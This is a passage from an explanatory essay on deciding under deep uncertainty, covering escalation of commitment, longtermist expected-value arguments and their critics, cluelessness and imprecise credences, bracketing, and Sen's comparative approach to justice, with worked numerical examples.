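After 12 rejections the chance is still just above 3.3 percent, so the novelist should submit once more and stop if she is rejected a 13th time. A writer who gave up after 5 rejections would abandon a third of all strong books. Morton and Paul are right that grit protects against this, but the novelist can get the same protection by setting a rule at the start that allows for many rejections, without ever raising her estimate of success.

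*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of reducing escalation of commitment in an experiment. Three were most effective: setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the project missed them, making failure less threatening to the people in charge, and judging those people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. ESCP Business School advises publicly announcing the largest acceptable loss before starting, so that people who stop at that point can't fairly be accused of inconsistency.

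For a distant goal, nobody can calculate the odds as neatly as the novelist does, and the people who set the rule know less than they will later. A government might fix a date, a budget and a result that it expects to see by then, much as some public plans specify signs that trigger the next step. Missing the target could lead to a review instead of automatic closure, so that the decision reflects what people have learned in the meantime. Staw's findings with students suggest that the reviewers should be people who did not choose the project, since those who did are the most likely to fund another round.

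## Do very large stakes make up for not knowing the path?

The novelist should stop after 13 rejections because an acceptance is worth only 30 times the effort of one submission. If it were worth 100 times the effort, she should never stop, since even a weak book has a 2 percent chance with each new agent. A large enough prize can justify pursuing a very unlikely goal. Some philosophers think humanity's future is such a prize, and that people can act for its sake while knowing almost nothing about the centuries in between.

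### The size of the future

Greaves and MacAskill call this view *strong longtermism*. Their paper circulated in 2021 and now appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. They argue that in the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or which career a person chooses, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They count the far future as starting roughly a hundred years from now.

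Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria. This saves about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

The stakes in the far future depend on how many people will live in it. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives in each century, there will be 10¹⁴ future people, or about 12,000 for everyone alive today. If people settle the solar system, the number could reach 10²⁷. The expected number depends mostly on the largest possibilities. A 50 percent chance that humanity dies out soon only halves it, but a 1 percent chance of a future with 10¹⁸ people multiplies it by 100.

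Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸, which would follow from a one-in-a-billion probability of settling the solar system. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, leaves out space settlement and conscious machines. Even on that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴, or a million lives. On the main estimate, it is worth 10¹⁶ lives.

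These sums give a future life the same weight as a present one. If lives lost 1 percent of their weight each year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about 1/23,000 of a present one. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount like this defeats their argument, but reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting future lives. The sums also assume that it is a loss if happy people never come to exist, which many philosophers deny.

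### Washing out and persistent states

The stakes matter only if somebody can affect them, and the effects of most good deeds seem to fade. A new well helps a village for decades, but after a thousand years the village will probably be much the same with or without it. This fading is called *washing out*. If it happens fast enough, an action's near-term effects determine its expected value, however many people live later.

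Greaves and MacAskill answer with the idea of a *persistent state*, a condition in which the world, having entered it, will on average remain for an extremely long time. An action's effects do not wash out if four conditions hold:

1. At least two persistent states are possible.
2. One is much better than another.
3. The world has not yet entered either, but may do so in the foreseeable future.
4. Something people can do now changes the probability of entering the better one.

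Extinction is the clearest example, because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is also persistent if humanity can expect a long future. This example fits the third condition loosely, since humanity already exists and the question is whether it will survive the present dangers. Greaves and MacAskill's other example is a dictatorship that uses advanced AI to suppress all opposition and then hands power to an AI with the same aims. Preventing this is good even if creating extra happy people has no value, because the world would have a large population either way.

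The four conditions greatly reduce what a planner has to know. A plan with ten steps requires ten probabilities. Under these conditions, the planner can calculate the expected gain by multiplying the change in the probability of one near transition by the difference in value per century and by the expected number of centuries, without forecasting who will govern in the year 5000. Similarly, the first ball added to Pólya's urn matters a great deal, although nobody can predict the later draws.

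But the planner still needs to forecast how long the state will last. Predicting that it will last a million years means predicting that nothing will end it in that time, including discoveries that, by Popper's argument, nobody can list today. Large stakes can make up for not knowing the steps after the transition, but they can't make up for not knowing whether an action affects the transition or how long the result will last.

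Greaves and MacAskill add that a society that knows of no worthwhile action could pay for research to find one, or invest the money until somebody does. Critics would therefore have to show that no such action exists now and that almost certainly none will be found. This argument helps people who do not know the path, though investing the money depends on later governments spending it well. Greaves and MacAskill judge that investment returns would outweigh even a 90 percent risk of misuse over a century, or about 2 percent a year.

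### The asteroid calculation

Asteroid detection is Greaves and MacAskill's best-documented example. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids near Earth, and the chance that an undetected one at least 10 kilometres across will hit within a century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and that a warning would lower the risk of extinction by a twentieth. Multiplying the three figures gives a 1 in 300 billion chance that finding the remaining asteroids prevents extinction.

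Finding them would cost at most $1.2 billion, so each $100 lowers the risk of extinction by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 spent this way would save about 0.00003 lives in expectation, about 1/900 of what it would save if spent on bednets. The two would be equal if the expected number of future lives were about 9 × 10¹⁶.

Greaves and MacAskill give similar figures for other ways to spend $100. The figure for bednets is 0.025 lives saved in every column, because it includes only their near-term effects.

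| Lives saved per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| NASA's past asteroid survey | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, only the past survey and AI safety beat bednets, and nobody can fund the past survey again. The AI figure assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 percent, and that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports these numbers. If both were 0.001 percent, AI safety spending would save only 0.001 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable,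 but on the restricted estimate their case depends on the option with the weakest evidence.

### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks how long an effect must last to outweigh near-term good. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 healthy years of life. Research on preventing catastrophes would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

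He puts a cautious number on "slightly" by supposing that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by at least 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he assumes it produces two trillionths of the gain, which raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Tarsney then allows for events that would erase the difference, since a later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, or another intelligent species might take humanity's place. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−rt), and the average wait for the first one is 1/*r* years.

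Suppose first that humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion healthy years of life every year. The research adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion, or 0.00012 expected healthy years, for each year that the difference lasts. For the research to match the health programmes, the difference must last about 83 million years on average, so *r* must be below about 0.000000012 a year. Even if the difference lasted 500 million years, Tarsney's cautious limit for life on Earth, the research would be only six times as good as the health programmes.

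The result changes if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that they spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time, while the chance that the difference survives shrinks exponentially. The exponential decline eventually outweighs this growth, but the total can become enormous first. The table shows the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

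| Yearly rate of erasing events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity settles space, the research has the higher expected value when *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3 percent a century. Tarsney thinks this is plausible but not obvious. The results also depend on his deliberately low estimate of what $1 million can do. If the money raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and future people on Earth produced 100 times as much value as people do today, the research would have the higher expected value even without settlement, as long as *r* was below 0.006 a year.

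The case for the research does not depend on confidence in the favourable assumptions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement, and a further 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is one in a million or less. The joint probability is one in a million, and a millionth of 47 million is 47, so the research is still worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney concludes that people who simply maximise expected value should be longtermists, though perhaps on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

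### Thorstad on how few choices qualify

The conditions for a persistent state are hard to meet. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that the asteroid survey may have met them but argues, for three reasons, that most human decisions do not.

Thorstad first argues that the probability of a large lasting effect usually falls faster than the size of the effect grows. Economists who look for lasting effects of historical events have found surprisingly few. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the most and least heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly in population, poverty or consumption. Possible exceptions include the effect of the African slave trade on social trust, but he notes that researchers dispute many of them and that most of the events involved also did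 comparable harm or good at the time.

The next reason is that good and bad possibilities tend to cancel when evidence is weak. Thorstad illustrates this with a model in which a forecaster starts with no idea whether an act will help or harm, then receives a noisy forecast of its value. The forecaster should multiply the forecast by 1/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the starting beliefs. If the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the starting beliefs, *N* is 100, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved should count as about 10. With the same *N*, a forecast of a trillion lives would still count as about 10 billion, so the correction defeats longtermism only if the noise grows along with the forecast. That seems likely, since the largest forecasts also cover the most distant future.

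Finally, people choose among the options they have thought of. Treating 17 particular children for blindness on 17 particular days might improve the course of history, but nobody could identify the right children and days.

Asteroid detection largely avoids these problems. Extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and the survey was an option people already knew about. Thorstad doubts that efforts against engineered pandemics or dangerous AI avoid them as well. He points out that donors from the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, put at least $30 million into the AI company OpenAI to make it more careful. They lost their influence on its board in 2023, and the money may have sped up the development they feared.

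Bombed cities are weak evidence about extinction, because they can regain their population from elsewhere, as an extinct species cannot. Thorstad shows that a large future doesn't turn every choice into a choice about the far future. This doesn't refute Greaves and MacAskill, who defend their view only for the most important decisions. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise acknowledge that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view.

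### Schwitzgebel's washout argument

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and rejects any appeal to the very distant future. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes and disputes an earlier essay in which he argued that humanity cannot survive a 1 percent risk of extinction per century for a million years. The chance of surviving that long would indeed be about 1 in 10⁴³. At that risk, humanity would last 100 more centuries on average, which at 10 billion lives a century makes 10¹² future lives, a hundredth of the restricted estimate. But that figure assumes the risk is certain to stay at 1 percent. A 10 percent chance that it soon falls low enough for humanity to last a million years would add 10¹³ lives.

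Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, makes a narrower argument, which concerns only the future more than a billion years away. If an action's good effects have a 50 percent chance of washing out in each century, the chance that they last a billion years is below 1 in 10^1,000,000. He also tries much more generous numbers, with a 1 percent chance that humanity becomes safe and permanently adopts good values within 10,000 years, and after that only a 1 percent chance in each million years that the benefits end. Even if humanity does become safe and adopt those values, the chance that the benefits then last a billion years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004 percent.

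Schwitzgebel compares the chance that an action today produces a trillion good lives a billion years from now with a voter's chance of deciding an election, which is about one in ten million if ten million people vote. He thinks the chance of producing those lives must be many orders of magnitude smaller, because billions of later people will have their own plans and will be closer to the result.

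This is a strong reason to discount benefits a billion years away, but not all earlier benefits. On his generous numbers, the benefits would last 100 million years on average once humanity was safe. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives. One percent of that is 10¹⁴, which equals Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. But at a 50 percent loss per century, almost nothing remains after a thousand years. The disagreement is therefore largely about Tarsney's *r*. In practice, Schwitzgebel supports the actions longtermists recommend because he thinks they are plausibly good over a thousand years.

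Schwitzgebel also raises a problem with infinity. Some cosmological theories imply that the universe lasts forever and that every act has infinitely many good and bad effects. If someone gives such a theory even a 0.1 percent chance, the expected value of any act includes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. This problem applies equally to a bednet charity and to asteroid detection, so it gives no reason to prefer the near future. Avoiding it does require some time limit on the calculation, and Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who sets the limit on grounds of ignorance may have to set it much earlier. He also argues that nobody can tell which acts would help or harm the distant future, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

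### Tiny chances of enormous value

Suppose a rescuer can save 1,000 people for certain, or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times more, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 will die. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it always favours such gambles when the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

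They reply that avoiding fanaticism also has unwelcome consequences, and cite an argument by Beckstead and Thomas. A person starts with a guaranteed benefit and is repeatedly offered a swap for a gamble with a 1 percent smaller chance of winning and a much larger prize. Each swap looks attractive, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of winning is one in a trillion. To avoid that result without being inconsistent, the person must refuse a swap somewhere. That could mean, for example, preferring a 50 percent chance of saving a billion people to a 49.5 percent chance of saving any number at all.

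Greaves and MacAskill also argue that a whole society's chances of making a difference are not so small. People don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, though the risk of death is about one in a million. By their estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. For an individual who gives $10,000, the chance is one in ten billion, which they admit may be too small to rely on.

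This reply is weaker where the value also depends on an unlikely future. On the low estimate, finding the remaining asteroids beats bednets by about 12 to 1. But if the estimate rests on a one in a billion chance of settling the solar system, that value requires both the settlement and detection preventing extinction, which has a 1 in 300 billion chance. The joint probability is about 3 in 10²¹.

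Schwitzgebel suggests lowering credence sharply for every tenfold increase in the promised benefit, as one would with a mugger who offers ever larger rewards for one's wallet. If credence falls faster than the benefit grows, enormous promised benefits add little to the expected value. Greaves and MacAskill answer that no known scientific obstacle rules out space settlement, so it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that it will never happen. Tarsney reports that one reviewer would put the chance of some of his most favourable assumptions as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is too confident, but concedes that the evidence does not settle the matter.

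Tarsney proposes measuring how much a choice depends on such chances by how much of the extreme probability one would have to ignore before the choice changed. On pessimistic assumptions, the case for spending his $1 million on catastrophe prevention might depend on a combined probability of 1 in 10¹⁸ or less. On optimistic assumptions, that probability could be 1 in 100 million or more. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in a billion would therefore fund the health programmes on the pessimistic assumptions and catastrophe prevention on the optimistic ones.

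## What if we cannot tell whether a step helps or harms?

In Tarsney's example, $1 million of research raises humanity's chance of survival by a tiny amount, which is an enormous benefit if the future is large enough. If the research might lower that chance instead, a larger future also makes the possible harm larger, so a planner can't decide what to do from the size of the stakes alone. The planner faces *cluelessness*, which means having no justified view on whether an action's overall consequences are good or bad.

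### How unforeseen consequences swamp the foreseen ones

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out his reasoning. Many important acts, such as killing someone or having a child, change which people will exist in later generations. Many trivial acts do too, because they indirectly lead to a different child being born. Those people's lives have effects that nobody can foresee. The foreseeable consequences of an act are therefore a tiny part of the total, and if consequentialism were true, we could hardly ever tell right from wrong. We could not even say whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we plainly can, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

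We could count an act's effects only up to the point where someone else makes a free choice. This would make consequences easier to know, but it would also leave nobody with a reason to pursue a distant goal, since other people always have to take the later steps.

Another reply is that an act's effects fade over time, like ripples on a pond. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) rejects this with the example of someone who stops to help an old woman cross the road. Both of them then arrive at later places at different times, which slightly delays other people, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child a couple conceives. The number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. This is compatible with washing out, which concerns only the effects one can expect, because the actual effects grow even as they become harder to predict.

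The good and bad effects do not actually cancel out, either. Suppose the help is worth 1 unit, and the act also has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to be worth plus or minus 100 units. By the square-root rule for coin flips, these effects typically add up to about 10,000 units, positive or negative. The chance that helping turns out better than walking past is then about 50.4 percent.

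### Simple cluelessness

Greaves nevertheless thinks the choice is easy, because it depends on expected value. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. A reasonable person gives both stories the same credence, so they cancel out, and the expected value of helping remains 1 unit higher. This kind of case is called *simple cluelessness*. The same reasoning answers Lenman's example. If the unknown effects of the Holocaust also cancel out in expectation, its known victims remain a decisive reason against it.

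Lenman objects that this relies on the *principle of indifference*, which tells people to give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can give contradictory answers. If "red" and "not red" get equal credence, the chance that an unseen book is red is one half, but if ten colours get equal credence, it is one tenth. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false and that nobody yet knows how to restrict it properly. But she points out that statisticians rely on something like it when they analyse medical trials, so people who reject it entirely would have no grounds for trusting their doctors. An Effective Altruism Forum essay with the same title as Lenman's, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, also holds that stakes we cannot see do not undermine ordinary judgments of expected value.

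### Complex cluelessness

The estimate that bednets save one life per $4,000 spent leaves out most of their effects. A child who survives adds to the population and may later have children, but parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would help the world and that it would harm it. Some critics also worry that when foreign charities provide health care, governments face less pressure to provide it themselves.

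Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable consequences would be systematically better than another's, other reasons to think they would be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Unlike the considerations in the old woman's case, which were symmetrical, evidence that the world is overpopulated differs in kind from evidence that it is underpopulated. We therefore have no basis for assuming that the two balance exactly.

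*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The boundary does seem blurred, since even driving to work has a few systematic effects. But that does not make helping the old woman as doubtful as changing the size of a population.

Greaves finds the same structure in decisions to go to war, raise taxes to pay for schools, have children or give up caffeine. Most people settle such questions by judgment, without much distress. She concludes that donors who feel paralysed are overreacting, or that something else explains their discomfort.

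### Credences that cover a range

An *imprecise credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a range of probabilities because the evidence does not support a single number. Someone with such a credence can compare an act's expected value with those of the alternatives at each probability in the range.

Suppose we know only that a policy's probability of success, *p*, is between 0.3 and 0.6. Success gains 10 units, failure loses 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. The policy's expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, which ranges from −4 to +2. It is positive only if *p* is above 0.5. Since we don't know whether *p* is above 0.5, we cannot tell whether the policy is better or worse than doing nothing.

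Now suppose somebody improves the policy so that it yields one extra unit whether it succeeds or fails.

| Credence in success | Extra benefit | Expected value | Better than doing nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Exact tie |
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 | −4 to +2 | No verdict |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 1 | −3 to +3 | No verdict |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 5 | +1 to +7 | Yes |

The extra unit would have broken an exact tie between the two options, but here only an improvement of more than 4 units would settle which is better. This matters because people often treat an act they cannot judge as if it were worth zero, and then choose based on a small known benefit.

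Philosophers disagree about what a person may do in such a case, and Greaves considers three rules. Under a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative does better on every probability in the range, so the planner may either adopt the policy or do nothing. Under a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative does better on any of those probabilities, so both choices are wrong. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether adopting the policy is permissible, and she thinks this rule best explains why the choice feels so uncomfortable.

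It is harder to tell whether an action helps or harms when it works through a long chain of causes. Suppose a planner is 90 percent sure of the direction in which each link acts on the next. If the planner's errors are independent, the probability that the whole chain works in the intended direction is 66 percent for five links, 55 percent for ten and 51 percent for twenty. (Two wrong links cancel, so the probability never falls below half.) A planner with these exact credences still has a slight reason to act. But if the planner can only place the credence for one of the ten links somewhere between 40 and 60 percent, the probability for the whole chain is somewhere between about 49 and 51 percent, and the planner no longer has even that slight reason.

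### What nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities still requires a list of outcomes. *Unawareness* means not having thought of, or being unable to grasp, some of the outcomes that matter. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of promoting science.

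The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an idea or fact a *crucial consideration* if taking it into account would overturn a judgment about what to do. For example, faster economic growth makes people richer, but richer people tend to eat more meat, so someone who starts to count the suffering of farm animals may come to see growth as harmful. Early warnings about dangerous AI seemed clearly useful, but they may have encouraged people to found the companies that now build it.

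In a series of essays that includes *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that such reversals undermine intuitive comparisons of long-run strategies. People can reasonably trust their judgment that a sandwich won't kill them, although it might do so in some way they have never thought of, because they understand roughly how food works and have eaten many sandwiches safely. When they judge that one strategy is better than another for everyone who will ever live, the mechanisms are unfamiliar, nobody has seen the results, and people who thought hard about the question have repeatedly discovered that they had the direction wrong. Like the extra unit in the table, an intuition that a strategy is good then counts for something, but too little to settle the matter.

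DiGiovanni concludes that we have no justification for thinking any strategy better than another for the world as a whole, across all places and times. This conclusion applies only to the impartial good, so honesty and care for the people we love still give us reasons to act.

The weakest part of this argument is the record of reversals. A list of overturned judgments doesn't give an error rate unless someone also counts the judgments that survived, which nobody has done. The opposing evidence is limited too. Specialists did well at forecasting nuclear proliferation over 25 years, but they were scored on whether an event would happen, not on whether a policy would turn out to be good over a thousand years.

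In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays, but the judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who have written together in defence of taking cluelessness seriously, so the judges' decision is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

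### Greaves and MacAskill's reply

Greaves and MacAskill argue that a large donation differs from a trivial act because it has an intended effect. Research to make AI safer might backfire, but they think it would be too pessimistic to say it is as likely to do harm as good. They handle unawareness by adding a "catch-all" possibility, with its own probability and value, for everything the planner has not thought of. The planner might decide differently after learning more, but that does not make the current decision irrational.

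The catch-all helps only if somebody can put a value on it. Suppose a policy's known effects are worth 10 units, but there is a 40 percent chance that something undiscovered makes the policy worth either +100 or −100 instead. If good and bad surprises are equally likely, they cancel, and the policy's expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. If the planner can say only that a surprise has a 40 to 60 percent chance of being bad, the expected value lies between −2 and +14, so the planner cannot tell whether to expect benefit or harm.

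Greaves and MacAskill say that even if we use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, no reasonable range would include a probability on which AI safety spending saves only 0.001 lives per $100. They are less sure of this than of their claim about single probabilities. But saving 0.001 lives is still a benefit, and the objection is that the range might include probabilities on which the spending does more harm than good.

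Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, accept that people may be able to say which persistent states are good, but doubt that people know which actions lead to them. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.

Even when an act is far more likely to help than to harm, we may be unable to tell whether its expected effect is good or bad. Suppose an intervention moves 10 percentage points of probability from a bad future to a good one, and 1 point from the bad future to a terrible one. If the good future is between 1 and 10 units better than the bad one, and the terrible future is between 5 and 20 units worse, the expected change lies between −0.1 and +0.95.

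Greaves and MacAskill's reply therefore assumes that the path from the act to the persistent state is short enough for people to know whether the act helps or harms. This is plausible for an asteroid survey, which has few obvious ways to backfire, but much less plausible for attempts to influence how companies or governments behave.

### Insisting on a single best guess

Many decision theorists would tell the planner to choose the most reasonable probability and act on it. In the first example, the midpoint, 0.45, gives an expected value of −1, so the planner should reject the policy. But a planner who weighed the same reasons slightly differently might settle on 0.52, which gives +0.4.

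The philosopher Adam Elga argues that people without exact credences can pass up a certain gain. Suppose someone offers the planner two bets in turn. The first pays 12 units if the policy succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, and the second pays 12 if the policy fails and loses 10 if it succeeds. Judged separately, each bet has a positive expected value on some probabilities in the range and a negative one on others, so the liberal rule permits the planner to refuse both. Yet accepting both guarantees a gain of 2 units. The planner can avoid this mistake by choosing between whole plans, since accepting both bets beats refusing both on every probability. A planner who did not know that the second bet was coming had no certain gain to plan for.

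The case for requiring a planner to give a single probability is stronger when people can check their guesses and learn whether 0.45 serves them better than 0.52. Requiring one therefore assumes that the planner knows enough about the path to prefer one number to nearby ones, which is more often true of the next step than of the whole route.

### Setting aside the effects one cannot judge

Kollin and colleagues propose *bracketing*, which means deciding by the effects one can judge and leaving out the rest. They adapt an example by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen in which a donor can pay for bednets or grant a sick child's wish. The nets are worth 10 units to a child who would otherwise die, and the wish is worth 1 to the sick child. Future generations lose 100 units if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they do not. The chance that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor grants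 the wish, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor buys the nets, because the population may then grow.

The wish then has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50, or 6. The nets have an expected value of between −60 and +15. Because 6 falls within that range, expected value doesn't settle which option is better. Bracketing leaves out the future generations, because the donor cannot tell which option would be better for them. That leaves 10 for the nets and 1 for the wish, so the donor buys the nets.

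The simplest version, which leaves out every individual whose interests are unclear, can go badly wrong. Suppose option A gives Ada 1 unit and gives 10 to either Ben or Cleo, while option B gives Ada nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cleo would have missed out under A. Nobody has any idea which of the two A would favour, so it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Cleo. With both left out, only Ada counts and the simplest version favours A, although B always produces 20 units in total and A only 11. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that looks for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so this version correctly favours B.

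Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle. Kollin and colleagues show that planning ahead protects the decision-maker from a certain loss from such rankings, but they suspect that their method sometimes fails to recommend gathering useful information. Their co-author DiGiovanni has raised a different worry, that the answer this kind of reasoning gives depends on how one groups the effects. A donor might be sure that the nets save a child and unsure about the other effects, but also sure that the nets slightly lower the chance of one particular wonderful future and unsure about the rest taken together, including the child.

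To use bracketing, a planner must be able to judge part of the path separately from the rest. For many choices that part is the beginning, and Kollin and colleagues accept that their theory favours helping people in the near future. Bracketing can justify the first steps of a long plan if they do some good in themselves. But it can't justify making a sacrifice at the start for a benefit that comes only at the end, because it leaves that benefit out.

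### Gaining knowledge and capacity first

When weighing the probabilities can't settle whether a step would help, a person may be able to find out by testing it. Suppose the planner can run a trial that shows for certain whether the policy would succeed, but running it lowers the final value by 1 unit. The planner then adopts the policy only if it works, which has an expected value of 10*p* − 1, or between 2 and 5. At every probability in the range, this is better than doing nothing, and it is better than adopting the policy at once by between 3 and 6 units. The trial remains the best option across the range as long as it lowers the final value by less than 3 units.

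More generally, people could save money, do research or give more resources to successors who share their values and will know more. The writer Brian Tomasik supports this by imagining an altruist in 1800, who could not have foreseen the next two centuries but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection would be worth promoting. DiGiovanni replies that success over two centuries on Earth is weak evidence about the whole future. These steps can also do harm. Money that is saved cannot meet urgent needs, research may draw attention to a bad idea, and a growing movement may provoke opposition or lose sight of its original aims.

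These objections apply more strongly to building up influence than to a small trial, which has few side effects. But a trial is useful only if people can learn from it whether a step helps or harms while they can still change course. A government can vaccinate one district and learn within a few years whether the vaccine harms people, but it can't use a trial to learn how a larger population will affect the world in 500 years.

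## Is it better to steer by a distant ideal or by nearby improvements?

A government that cannot tell how its policies will affect people in 500 years could give up distant goals and fix current problems instead. Political philosophers have argued about this choice mainly in connection with justice. Ideal theorists think reformers should work out what the best possible society would look like and steer towards it, while problem-solvers think reformers should find and remove particular injustices without aiming at an ideal society.

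### Climbing without a map

The philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped the debate, held that a picture of a just society gives reformers a long-term goal to work towards, usually gradually. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, objects that nobody needs such a picture to improve things. We can tell whether Kilimanjaro or Mount McKinley is higher without knowing that Everest is higher than both. Similarly, we can judge that insuring the 40 million or more people in the United States who then lacked medical insurance would have made the country more just, though still far from perfect. The 18th-century campaigners against slavery did not have to describe a perfectly just world either.

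Sen also denies that knowing the ideal would help much with such comparisons, because societies fall short of it in different ways. Suppose one country censors its newspapers and another leaves poor people without doctors. Knowing that a perfect society would do neither doesn't tell us which country is less just.

One reply, in Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), is that comparisons depend on ideal theory, because someone must decide how to weigh principles of justice against each other, or whether to sacrifice one generation for later ones. Comparisons do need standards, but on Sen's view, as Wiens explains in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2017), those standards don't require a picture of the ideal, just as a climber can measure height without a map that shows the summit.

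The philosopher A. John Simmons gave what Wiens considers perhaps the most acclaimed reply to Sen. Simmons holds that the purpose of reform is to reach the best society, which he compares to the highest peak. Climbers who only go uphill may end up on a lower peak, where every further step leads down. Sen accepts that a series of improvements need not lead to the best society, but his reason is that people may never be able to rank all the options. He doesn't think this matters much, since they can still agree on many improvements.

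Simmons's objection has force only if there is more than one peak. If every slope leads to a single summit, as on Mount Fuji, climbing is enough. Neufeld and Watson argue in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?* that even then, people may have to choose between mountains. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, and followers of Rawls could support the same reforms for a while and then disagree about which further changes are improvements. Someone who already had a rough picture of both ideals could choose between them before that point.

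### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

The landscape has several peaks when institutions affect one another. *Social Reform in a Complex World* (Barrett 2020) relates this to the *theorem of the second best*, which the economists Lipsey and Lancaster proved. A market produces an efficient outcome if it meets certain conditions, but if it can't meet all of them, meeting more of them may make people worse off.

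Suppose a town's only factory pollutes the river, pays nothing for the pollution and has no competitors. In the ideal arrangement, several firms would compete and each would pay for the damage it did. Making each unit of the product costs 20 and does 30 worth of damage. The keenest buyer would pay 100 for a unit, and each further buyer would pay 1 less than the one before. The table shows the yearly net benefit to the town, which is what the product is worth to its buyers minus the production cost and the damage.

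| Arrangement | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, no pollution charge (today) | 40 | 1,200 |
| Competing firms, no pollution charge | 80 | 800 |
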